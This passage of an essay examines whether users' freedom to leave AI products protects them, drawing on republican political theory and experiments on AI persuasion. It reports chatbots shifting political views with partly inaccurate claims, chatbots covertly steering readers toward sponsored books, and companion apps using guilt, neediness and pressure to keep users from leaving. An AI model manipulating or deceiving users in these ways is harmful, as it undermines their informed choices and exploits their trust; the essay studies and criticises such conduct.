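Facebook's Oversight Board has firmer powers in one respect, because the company has promised to follow the board's rulings on individual posts, though its policy recommendations are only advice. An AI company could create a similar board and let it delay the retirement of a model that many people depend on. Lazar's objection would still apply, since the company would have chosen to create the board and could presumably abolish it.

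Users might get more from a few specific promises. Lai suggests letting them save an archive, keep using an old model for a time, or carry parts of a relationship over to the new one. A company could also put a minimum notice period, perhaps three months, in its contract with subscribers, who could then enforce it without organising a protest. Such notice would have helped the owner of a companion called Hugh, who wrote after the first removal, "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye."

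## The case for looking at unequal power

Before OpenAI retired GPT-4o for good, it gave users about two weeks' notice. It could have given them six months or none, and they had no way to hold it to any notice period. The republican tradition in political philosophy, which is unrelated to the American Republican Party, objects to power like this even when its holder behaves well.

The standard example is a slave with a kind master, who never whips him and lets him spend his days as he likes. If freedom means only that nobody interferes, this slave is fairly free, and he becomes freer as he learns to read his master's moods and stay on his good side. Most people find that absurd. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, explains that it is absurd because the slave does as he wishes only with his master's permission.

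Pettit borrows an image from Isaiah Berlin, who thought that a person chooses freely if all her options are open doors. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could shut one. A doorkeeper can remove an option, attach a penalty to it, or mislead the person about it through lies or manipulation. An assistant that falsely described its rivals as unsafe would mislead its users about their options.

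A subscription is nothing like slavery, and Pettit accepts that domination comes in degrees. But a user who has learned which phrasings stop her assistant from lecturing her is a little like a slave who has learned to read his master's moods. She is better off than before, but the next update could undo that. Republicans would address this by reducing the master's power over others rather than by improving his character. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, they want either to curb his arbitrary power or to make others less dependent on him. Easier exit makes people less dependent, so it has a place in the republican view.

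### Frank Lovett's three conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes the political theorist Frank Lovett's 2010 account, in which one person dominates another when the weaker depends on the relationship, the stronger has more power within it, and that power is arbitrary. Dependence is mostly a matter of how much someone would lose by leaving. Someone who could easily get an equally good job tomorrow depends very little on her boss, probably too little for him to dominate her.

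Lovett considers power arbitrary unless it is reliably controlled by effective rules that everyone knows. Pettit goes further and requires that the people subject to the power control it themselves. Suppose an AI company publishes exact rules about when its assistant may recommend products, and an outside auditor enforces them. The company's power over recommendations would no longer be arbitrary by Lovett's standard, but it would be by Pettit's, because users had no say in the rules. Lovett accepted his standard's uncomfortable implication that racial segregation in the American South might have stopped being domination if officials had strictly followed explicit rules, though it would still have been oppressive.

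A woman whose AI assistant manages her money, for example, could switch to a rival assistant in ten minutes and lose nothing. But the assistant has read four years of her bank statements, she has little idea how it works, and its maker can change what it recommends at any time without telling her. A shop worker, by contrast, would struggle to find another job, but his union contract limits what his manager may do. The scores below, from 0 to 1, are invented.

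| | Cost of leaving | Imbalance of power | Arbitrariness | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's user | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| Shop worker | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.12 |

If domination is the sum of the three conditions, the company dominates its user more than the manager dominates his worker. If it is their product, the manager dominates more, and a user who could leave without losing anything would not be dominated at all, however much power the company had. Lovett's remarks about the worker who can easily find another job suggest something closer to a product. On that reading, being able to leave without losing anything is enough to prevent domination, so the sufficiency claim is right about domination, though perhaps not about other wrongs.

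But the conditions affect each other, because the company can use its power to make the woman more dependent. Suppose the assistant falsely tells her that moving her records would expose them to thieves. Leaving is still easy, but she now believes it isn't. If this raises the effective difficulty of leaving from 0.1 to 0.5, the product rises from 0.08 to 0.41, well above the worker's. Some theorists doubt that power and the difficulty of leaving are separate conditions at all. Leaving can also come too late. If the assistant talks her into a bad thirty-year mortgage on Monday, she will still have the mortgage after she switches assistants on Tuesday.

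### What exit adds, and when

Republican political theorists have written more about resources and voice than about exit. *'I'm Outta Here'* (2021) tries to correct this, using examples from public policy. It argues that rights of exit and low exit costs can be essential for protecting people from depending on someone else's arbitrary will, but that they help achieve the wider ideal of non-domination only under certain conditions.

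Disputes about employment suggest why conditions are needed. In the nineteenth century, American labour republicans complained that workers could leave any one boss but had to work for another. Taylor, who thinks exit the best protection against arbitrary power, would respond by increasing competition and giving workers grants to start their own firms. Bryan (2022), in *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market*, replies that even people with reasonable alternatives to a job may need someone else's cooperation or permission to produce anything. A translator who leaves her agency to work for herself might still rely on an AI company's model, on terms the company can change. *Capitalism, Class Conflict, and Domination* goes further and argues that capitalists dominate even workers whose basic income would let them give up employment altogether.

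Kolodny (2024), in *The Pecking Order*, starts from a different complaint, about being set beneath another person in a social hierarchy. Such a hierarchy consists of inequalities in power, authority or regard, which includes respect and courtesy. Many of these inequalities are harmless. Wilson (2024), in a review also titled *The Pecking Order*, describes the "tempering factors" that make an inequality matter less or not at all. The inequality may be brief, easy to escape or limited to a narrow subject, or the two people may be equals in another relationship, as a surgeon and her patient are when they vote.

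Being able to escape an unequal relationship makes it less objectionable, but doesn't settle whether it is acceptable. The makers of a chess app have some power over their users, but it covers only chess, and the users can stop playing. If someone talks to a companion app about everything in her life, her ability to delete it may be the only thing that makes its makers' power over her less objectionable. For Kolodny, the complaint would be about the makers and not the software, because he thinks only human beings can stand above or below one another.

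Kolodny's account also covers people who don't use an AI assistant and so have nothing to exit. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (2025), he distinguishes having power over a person from having more power than she does over other people. Suppose the head of an AI company can change what ten million citizens hear about a tax proposal. A woman who has never used an assistant can still complain that he has far more power over the public than she has. Sharp (2024) asks whether Kolodny adequately explains why hierarchy is objectionable in itself. This is a reasonable worry, since the woman may not care that the executive has more power than she does, as long as the tax proposal gets a fair hearing.

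### Many small influences

Lazar and his fellow philosopher Claire Benn think the problem is the power itself. They wrote about targeted advertising, newsfeeds and recommender systems, in which companies use AI to collect and analyse people's data, then target them with messages meant to change what they do. They call this "automated influence". Critics usually object to its effect on each user, but Benn and Lazar find most of those objections weak, because a targeted advert seldom changes anyone's behaviour, and little is at stake when it sells someone a different brand of shoe. They think the main wrong is structural and appears only when the small effects are added up.

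Suppose a campaign targets 10 million voters and has a 1 in 200 chance of getting each one to switch sides. It would move 50,000 votes, which could decide a close election. If the 100,000 most alert targets noticed the campaign and left the platform, it would still move 49,500. Benn and Lazar call this "stochastic manipulation". They think it does no grave wrong to any one voter, partly because an attempt that will probably fail shows her less disrespect than one that is sure to work. They object to it because it lets a few people steer a whole population without anyone's authorisation.

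Benn and Lazar use privacy to show how other people's choices can make one person's exit pointless. A company may be able to train a predictive model on data from only a fifth of its users, then guess sensitive facts about the rest from details they can't avoid revealing, such as what device they use. Someone who shares as little as possible is then hardly better protected than someone who shares everything. Her only real alternative is to stay off the internet, which is too much to ask, so Benn and Lazar conclude that her consent does not justify what the company does.

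Automated influence can also do damage even when it fails. People tend to think it works on others but not on themselves. A voter who believes software has programmed her opponents has little reason to argue with them in good faith.

Newspapers have swung elections too, and nobody authorised their owners to do so. But all of a newspaper's readers see the same front page, and a rival can answer it. A campaign that tailors its messages can promise lower taxes to one voter and higher spending to her neighbour, and neither will know what the other was promised.

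Benn and Lazar wrote before ChatGPT, and the results on r/changemyview suggest that conversation may be more effective than advertising. If so, and if trying to persuade someone is more disrespectful the likelier it is to work, then a chatbot's persuasion wrongs each person more seriously than an advert does and gives the chatbot's owner more power over the public. Benn and Lazar offer no easy remedy, because someone would need enough power to hold the companies to common standards, and they trust neither governments nor the companies with that power.

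### What the company has that the user lacks

A man selling funeral insurance outside a station knows nothing about a passing commuter beyond how fast she is walking. An AI assistant selling the same policy might have data showing that her father died in March, what his funeral cost, and that she worries about money late at night. The man moves on after four minutes because other people are passing, but the assistant can bring up the policy again every week for a year, at almost no cost and without embarrassment. He learns from a few hundred conversations, while the assistant's maker can compare millions to find out which wording sells best, and the commuter sees only her own.

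The company also decides what the assistant remembers, what it will discuss and when it changes. Other companies may decide whether she can bring her own AI tools. In *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights*, Boulos (2025) reported that Amazon was blocking ChatGPT and other AI tools, and that Salesforce had changed its terms to keep outside AI companies from using data in Slack, its messaging service. Boulos wants a legal right of access for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. An agent working for her could search many airlines for a cheap fare while the airlines' software tried to get her to pay more. Boulos works for a company that builds such agents, but his argument doesn't depend on that.

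Giving both sides equal power may not prevent domination. The philosopher Andreas Schmidt thinks two equally skilled gunslingers dominate each other if either could kill the other at will. In 2022, his argument led Lovett to drop the imbalance of power from his conditions for domination. MacRae, in *Does domination require unequal power?*, disagrees, arguing that without this requirement we would have to revise the concept of domination radically. If Schmidt is right, giving the buyer an agent as cunning as the seller's would leave each side exposed to the other's tricks, and both would still need rules against deception.

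### Loyal advisers

One person does not wrong another merely by knowing more. A patient goes to a doctor because the doctor knows more, and she tells him things she would not tell a neighbour. She would have reason to complain if he used what she told him to sell her an operation she didn't need.

A republican won't be satisfied with the doctor's good character alone, because even a kind master has arbitrary power. But doctors also have professional duties to put the patient's interests first, keep her confidences and avoid hidden conflicts of interest, and a doctor who breaks them can lose his licence. These duties make his power over her less arbitrary without reducing his knowledge.

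Similar duties would forbid the assistant that manages the woman's money from steering her towards a lender because the lender pays it commission. They could also require the assistant to tell her when a rival would serve her better, much as a family doctor refers a patient to a specialist. With only a right to leave, she has to work out for herself that she should go, whereas a duty of loyalty makes the better-informed party tell her.

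An assistant's loyalty is harder to define. An assistant loyal to what a novelist wants today may praise a bad chapter, but if it is loyal to her real interests, its maker has to decide what those are. Doctors have the same difficulty, but most patients want to get well, whereas users of a companion app have no common aim. Loyalty to the user can also be bad for other people, since an assistant with no other duties would help a man defraud his sister.

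Enforcement would also be difficult. Another doctor can often judge whether an operation was necessary, but an auditor can tell very little from one recommendation of a lender, and might need to compare thousands to see that they favour whoever pays.

Loyalty also wouldn't solve the problem that Benn and Lazar describe. Doctors disagree, so a patient can get a second opinion, and one doctor's mistake affects only his own patients. If half the voters in a country took advice from the same model, any error or bias in it would reach all of those voters, even if the model were loyal.

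### Whether the test condemns too much

Many people have power over others that they never misuse. A strong man could knock down most of his neighbours, a smooth talker could persuade a gullible friend to hand over her savings, and a nurse could infect the wound she is cleaning. If being able to interfere is enough for domination, all three dominate somebody, and so does every expert. Philosophers call this the problem of "cheap domination", because a wrong this common hardly seems worth complaining about. A test based on unequal power might then condemn an assistant merely for being well informed and persuasive.

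The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways to narrow the idea of domination. Marilyn Friedman counts only actual or attempted interference. This excludes the nurse, but it also excludes the kind master, and it implies that a wife who avoids her husband's temper by constantly flattering him is not dominated. McCammon counts only power that can simply replace one person's will with another's, as a slaveholder's can. This would exclude the talker, but also most AI influence, which works by changing what the user believes or wants.

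A better reply is that the checks on a person's power matter as much as its size. The nurse could lose her job and go to prison if she abused her power. The friend knows the talker about as well as the talker knows the friend, can argue back, and can warn everyone they both know. These checks don't remove the power, but they make it much less worrying. A user has few of them against an AI company.

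Kolodny doubts that this rescues the republican view, because other people will always be able to interfere with us, at least if enough of them act together. He thinks the complaint should instead be about being someone's inferior. A persuasive friend clearly gives us no grounds for that complaint, because friends are equals.

Republicans can also say that a relationship may be good as a whole and still be better with less arbitrary power in it. Parents have great power over their children, and nobody could remove all of it without destroying family life, but the law was right to give children some rights against them. Treated this way, the test supports stricter rules where power is greater and less restrained, without condemning every expert or assistant. Difficulty of leaving is one reason among several for strictness. A recipe app and an assistant that advises millions of voters might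 each take one click to delete, but the assistant would need much closer supervision.

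## Whether people can leave AI persuasion they do not notice

Leaving protects people best against influence that is slow and easy to see. Since 2025, large experiments have shown that a chatbot can change political opinions in about ten minutes, and that people often do not notice when one steers them towards a product.

### How much one conversation can do

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told the models which side to take, and participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The average difference between these participants and others who had no persuasive conversation was 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of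 model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who disagreed at the start.

Giving the models a user's existing opinions, or training them on personal details, added less than half a point to their persuasive effect. Telling them to focus on facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, and worked better than telling them to use stories or appeal to moral values. Chatting with a model moved people 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message it had written.

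About 81% of the models' factual claims were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. One version of GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right when told to rely on facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, since one model told to make things up made more false claims but was no more convincing. Accuracy may fall because a model that has to produce a lot of evidence quickly runs out of true things to say.

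*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025) studied real elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Each participant talked with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. A model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of a campaign advert. In Canada and Poland, the models moved opposing voters by about 10 points. According to Nature Asia (2025), the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so persuasion can work without secrecy. Some of the models' claims were false even though the researchers had told them to be truthful, and knowing that a model is trying to persuade you doesn't tell you which of its claims are false.

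In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders without telling participants which they were talking to. The AI moved opinions 8.2 points more than ordinary crowd workers did, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 4.6 more than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. After some of the debaters practised for eight hours with a coaching tool built around the same AI, they were still 4.1 points behind.

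The AI lost its advantage over the debaters only when it had to write at their length and speed. It normally answered in under a second with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. Under these limits, the AI also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

These conversations can affect what people do as well as what they think. In another of these experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and those who had talked with the AI gave on average about 15p more than those who had talked with a canvasser. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), participants could sign real petitions, and their names and email addresses went to the petition website.

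Participants in the *Science* study could leave after two exchanges and still collect their fee, but they averaged seven. Those in the comparison with human experts could also stop after two, and typically had six. Neither study compared people who could stop with people who couldn't, so the freedom to stop may have weakened the persuasive effect, but it didn't prevent it.

### What people take with them

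Leaving an app stops its nagging and can prevent further persuasion, but it doesn't undo a change of belief. If an argument has already convinced a user, she keeps the new belief after she leaves.

Time does some of that. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, had chatbots argue that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower fees that state colleges charge residents, and asked participants about it again five weeks later. Other researchers also went back to their participants:

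| Study | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | One month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues | More than a month | About a third |
| Chen and colleagues | Five weeks | 57% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, opinions | 5 to 10 months | About 14% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, donations | 4½ months | None detectable |

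The studies used different issues and scales, so the rows are only roughly comparable. But the studies suggest that a person who leaves and doesn't return will lose most of the effect within a year. That is too slow to protect her vote if she deletes the chatbot on Friday and votes on Tuesday. If she signed a petition, her name stays on it even if she changes her mind. If she keeps using the chatbot, it can repeat the argument. Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

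Keeping a belief after leaving a chat is not a harm in itself. If a chatbot uses accurate evidence to convince a man that his smoke alarm is too old to work, he is better off if he still believes it next month. Whether he has a complaint depends on how the chatbot convinced him and whether what it told him was true, and his freedom to end the chat doesn't determine either of those things.

### Steering that people miss

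In the political experiments, participants at least knew what the conversation was about. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested influence that is easier to miss. The researchers asked 2,012 keen readers of e-books to choose one from a real catalogue, using either a search engine or a chatbot. They had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

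| How participants met the sponsored books | Chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine put them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot promoted them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot promoted them, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot promoted them and hid that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually promoted. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. When the chatbot promoted the books without a label, only 22.3% of participants noticed any bias.

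We can use these figures to estimate roughly how much exit could have helped. If 1,000 people had used that chatbot, about 612 would have chosen a sponsored book and 223 would have noticed the bias. If everyone who noticed had left, and all of them were among the 612, then 777 shoppers would have remained, 389 of them with a sponsored book. Even under this assumption, which makes exit as effective as possible, half of those who stayed would have chosen a sponsored book, more than twice the rate with the search engine.

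Hiding the promotion made it less effective, so a company that wants to avoid suspicion has to give up some sales. That loss disciplines companies as exit is supposed to, but only weakly, because the hidden version's rate was still nearly double the search engine's. The stakes were low, though, since most participants would rather have had a dollar than the book they chose. They might be more careful when choosing a mortgage.

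An assistant can also influence people by choosing which ideas they consider. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes people who wrote with the help of an opinionated assistant. They accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had selected the ideas they saw. Such a writer could reject any suggestion and honestly say afterwards that the essay expressed her views. She would have no reason to leave, because she wouldn't know which other ideas she might have agreed with.

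People may not leave AI influence even when they notice it. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, found that AI help made writers seem more opinionated and more privileged. The writers objected to many of these distortions, but preferred the AI-assisted text even after the researchers had pointed them out, perhaps because they thought it was better written. Their readers could not choose between the versions, and the more the AI distorted the writing, the more it persuaded them.

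People are also bad at noticing false claims. In the comparison with human experts, participants who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had lied or made things up (correlation 0.05). The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. If people can't tell when a chatbot is misinforming them, the misinformation can't prompt them to leave.

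### Whether labels and warnings help

One obvious remedy, telling people that they are dealing with AI, did not clearly reduce persuasion in two studies. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. Some were told that an expert AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and some were told nothing about the author. The messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on average. Although 92% of those who saw a label believed it, the labels made no significant difference to how far people changed their minds. The only sign of an effect was among older participants, who responded less to the AI label than to the human one. Chen and colleagues similarly found that a chatbot that introduced itself as a human in conversation was no more persuasive than one that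 identified itself as an AI.

Research on health is less consistent. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reports that labelling a message as AI-written made it less persuasive in one group of studies, though strong arguments partly made up for this. In another study, a conversation with a model weakened people's belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories more when they thought they were talking to a human.

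The label may do little because it gives readers little reason to doubt the message. If a message argues that colleges should pay student athletes and its evidence looks sound, a reader may not mind whether a person or a program wrote it. She has more reason for suspicion if she learns that the author is biased. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, told some participants that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed. A strong version of this warning reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28%. Participants who read it wrote more and argued harder instead of giving up on the conversation, so in Hirschman's terms they responded with voice rather than exit.

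However, the warning made people harder to correct. The chatbot was arguing against beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that trade deficits shrink a country's wealth. A useful warning would help people resist bad arguments more than good ones, and a general reason for distrust doesn't do that. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that brief warnings can make people more resistant, based on experiments with 1,992 and 1,216 participants. The same problem could arise there, because someone who resists everything an AI tells her will also resist what is true.

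"Sponsored" labels disclose a motive, but they hardly helped the book buyers. With labels and a warning beforehand, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, and the drop from 61.2% was not statistically significant. A company could add such labels to its chatbot and lose very little business.

### In defence of leaving

Defenders of exit can point out that these experiments begin with people who have already agreed to talk. Most people avoid unwanted political persuasion by never starting the conversation. Chen and colleagues also tried to reach people who hadn't agreed, using paid adverts on Meta's platforms that offered a dollar for a conversation with a political chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert, 73 (less than 1%) said at least two things to the chatbot. If half of American adults saw it and responded in the same way, the chatbot would win about 57,000 votes. That could decide a very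 close election, but it is a small number for an advert seen by 130 million people.

This defence works well against a campaign's chatbot, which has to attract an audience, but less well against an assistant that people already use. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. If one of these chatbots favoured a candidate, its maker wouldn't need to pay anyone to listen. Chen and colleagues found earlier chatbots about as persuasive as campaign adverts, but *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven newer models and found them more persuasive than the adverts.

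People can also check what a chatbot says. A user who hears that rent control always causes shortages can ask another assistant, search the web or ring a friend who studied economics. This makes exit more useful, because she can leave for five minutes and come back better informed. But checking everything is slow. At two minutes per claim, checking the 37 claims in a typical conversation with the fast AI would take her well over an hour, about four times as long as the chat itself. She could sensibly check only the two or three claims that matter most to her, but she would first need some reason to doubt them.

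Open argument can also benefit people, and rules that kept chatbots from changing minds would take away some of those benefits. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, participants who read no warning moved 1.2 points on average towards the economists' view, on a scale from 0 to 4, after three rounds of conversation. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports that talking with a chatbot that played a political opponent made people less hostile to the other side. People were also more willing to talk with such a chatbot than with a human opponent. This may be partly because they can stop without offending anyone. If so, easy exit helps useful conversations start.

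The strongest evidence for this defence comes from the book buyers. After revealing which books were sponsored, the researchers let everyone decide again whether to keep the book or take a dollar. In the groups where the chatbot had promoted books, roughly a third had first kept their book, and that share fell by only about 5 percentage points. About six in seven of those who had wanted their book therefore still wanted it after learning about the steering.

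This suggests that the steering did most of them little harm. But they were choosing between a dollar and a book they had already picked, and were not offered the book they would have chosen without the chatbot. A person can also be content with her book and still object that someone was paid to choose it for her.

### Judging the influence instead of the exit

The rival view is that whether an influence is acceptable depends on how it works, not on whether the person can leave. The philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation in 2019 as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. They consider secrecy essential to manipulation. If they are right, the ability to leave is least useful against the influence that most needs controlling, because people are unlikely to leave over something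 they don't notice.

Their definition excludes some cases that seem manipulative, such as open guilt trips. El-Sayed and colleagues use a broader one, which also covers appeals to emotions that the person knows she is feeling. They call an AI system's output manipulative if it is likely to change what people believe or do by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, in a way that makes their decisions worse or less their own. They treat manipulation as a kind of persuasion, which they define as influence that people can, at least in theory, resist. This counts against the sufficiency claim, because if all manipulation is resistible in theory, a person's ability to resist doesn't show that nobody manipulated her.

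El-Sayed and colleagues also separate harm done by the process of influence from harm done by its outcome. An assistant might give a father good reasons to cook his child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient, in which case only the outcome is harmful. If the assistant instead frightened him into cooking a meal that was good for the child, he could still object to the process. Being able to stop using the assistant would not prevent either harm if the father learned of the problem only after dinner.

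Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, applies a similar argument to nudges, which change what people choose without removing any option. For example, an employer might enrol its staff in a pension plan and let them opt out. Defenders such as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue that the staff keep their choice and that every form has to have some default. Koralus thinks nudging becomes dangerous when AI nudges people in most of their decisions, because their priorities then come less and less from them. He also denies that nudges are inevitable in any sense that excuses them, because a choice can have a default that nobody designed to steer people, just as old towns acquired a layout that nobody planned.

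Koralus would prefer assistants that ask questions, as Socrates did, and let users reach their own conclusions. This would probably be an improvement, but an assistant that chooses the questions has some of the same power as the writing assistant that chose the ideas.

Judging influence by its quality also requires recognising bad influence, which is hard. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They gave the model a hidden goal, such as getting someone to support a policy. In one version they told it to use manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, and in the other they told it not to deceive anyone. In the conversations about public policy, these tactics appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies in the first version and 8.8% in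 the second. Yet the two versions were about equally effective at changing people's minds, and both were more effective than information cards. The manipulative instructions did help in some of the tests on investments and health supplements.

So a company could stop its assistant from appealing to guilt and fear and still have a very persuasive product. A rule against manipulation would therefore leave much of AI's power over opinion in place. This doesn't refute the rival view, whose defenders object to manipulation even when it fails.

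It is also unclear whether the most effective technique, making many claims, is ordinary persuasion. A chatbot that makes 37 claims in a quarter of an hour may persuade a user because each claim gives her another reason, or because one of them is the reason she needed. Either would be ordinary persuasion. But she may also take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them, in which case the chatbot is exploiting a mental shortcut. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't distinguish these explanations. A cautious developer could have its assistant give fewer arguments and pause for questions, and an honest assistant would lose little by doing so.

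### What the law and the developers forbid

The bans in the European Union's AI Act, which took effect in February 2025, depend on how an AI system influences people, not on whether they can leave it. Article 5 bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if these seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The techniques must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Another clause bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation in a similarly harmful way.

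Article 5 doesn't make freedom to leave a defence. The ban concerns a user's ability to make an informed decision, and being able to close the app doesn't inform her, though a company might argue that it left her able to decide for herself. The requirement of significant harm protects companies much more. Someone who ends up with a sponsored e-book has hardly suffered significant harm, although Akbulut and colleagues point out that many small harms may add up to a large one.

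AI developers have gone further in the rules for their own models. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude says it should change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and appeal to emotion only where this is accurate and relevant. It also gives a test that doesn't depend on harm: if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. The constitution also says people should return to Claude as they would to a friend who does them good, not because they feel compelled to.

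Under the constitution, Claude should tell users when it can't help with something, even if the business deploying it would prefer otherwise, so that they can look for help elsewhere. But this is an extra protection, and nothing in the document excuses manipulation on the ground that the user could have left.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec don't excuse it either. They forbid the assistant to steer users towards its own agenda, whether by psychological manipulation or by leaving out relevant facts. They also forbid political persuasion tailored to a particular person or group, but allow persuasive political writing for a general audience. The ban on tailoring usefully makes it harder for a campaign to promise different things to different voters. But in the *Science* study, tailoring added less than half a point to a chatbot's effect, while an instruction to pile up facts added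 more than two.

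## Whether companion apps weaken the wish to leave

A companion app can change what people think about leaving it, just as a chatbot that argues for rent control changes what they think about rent control. Most companion apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases or adverts, so their makers gain when users stay longer. An app might delay a user who wants to leave, or it might make her stop wanting to. She can end a delay by closing the app, but her right to leave doesn't help her if she no longer wants to.

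### What apps reply to a goodbye

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before they leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found a farewell in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in two collections from newer AI companions. Farewells were more common in longer conversations, and the share passed 50% in some of the longest. The most involved users are therefore the most likely to tell an app that they are about to leave.

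To see how apps respond when a user says goodbye, the researchers audited six popular ones, with GPT-4o playing the user. In each of 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o exchanged four messages with a companion and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". In five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies (37%) used at least one manipulative tactic, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, used none in 200 replies, which brings the overall rate to 31%.

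The researchers identified six tactics. The most common was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?"), which appeared in 34% of the manipulative replies. Others implied that the companion would suffer without her (21%), pressed her for an answer (20%), hinted at something she would miss (16%) or described holding her back by force (13%), and 3% ignored her goodbye. The shares total more than 100%, presumably because some replies used more than one tactic.

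These replies came after only four exchanges, before an app could have learned much about the user. The researchers don't know whether developers intended them or they emerged from training. On Character.ai, users also create the characters, and someone who designs a jealous character may want it to object when she leaves. But the results for Flourish suggest that a company can make a companion that lets users leave without objecting.

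### What keeps people talking

The researchers then tested the tactics in experiments with more than 3,300 American adults. In one, 1,161 people each chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and sent a goodbye message. Jessie replied either neutrally or with one of five tactics from the audit, and participants could leave at once or talk for up to ten more minutes. In another, 1,137 people read a short scripted exchange from a fictional app and rated their intention to stop using it.

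| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Describes holding the user back | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Presses for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
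| Says the companion needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

The hint worked best. After Jessie replied "before you go, I want to say one more thing", people sent 3.6 more messages on average, compared with 0.23 after a neutral goodbye. The study's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, comes from this comparison. In absolute terms, the hint added about three messages and 80 seconds. If it worked every night for a year, that would add up to about eight hours.

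Curiosity helped explain the effect of the hint, and anger helped explain the extra messages after all five tactics, since some people stayed to tell Jessie off. People did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. In about 75% of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the participant repeated that they were leaving, and 43% of participants replied politely. Just after Jessie "grabbed" one person by the arm, that person offered to talk again "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST".

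So most of these people still wanted to leave. The tactics delayed them, and some of the engagement the experiment counted was people trying to get away. A further experiment with 1,160 people found that the hint worked as well after a five-minute chat as after a fifteen-minute one, so it seems to work without much of a relationship.

### Exit punishes the crude tactics

Some of the tactics could drive customers away, and defenders of exit expect such losses to discipline companies. Compared with the neutral reply, the message about holding the user back raised the intention to quit by 28 points, and the needy one by 24. Both also made people more willing to warn others about the app. After the Jessie experiment, one participant posted a screenshot on Reddit, where others called the chatbot "clingy" and "possessive" and compared it to their exes.

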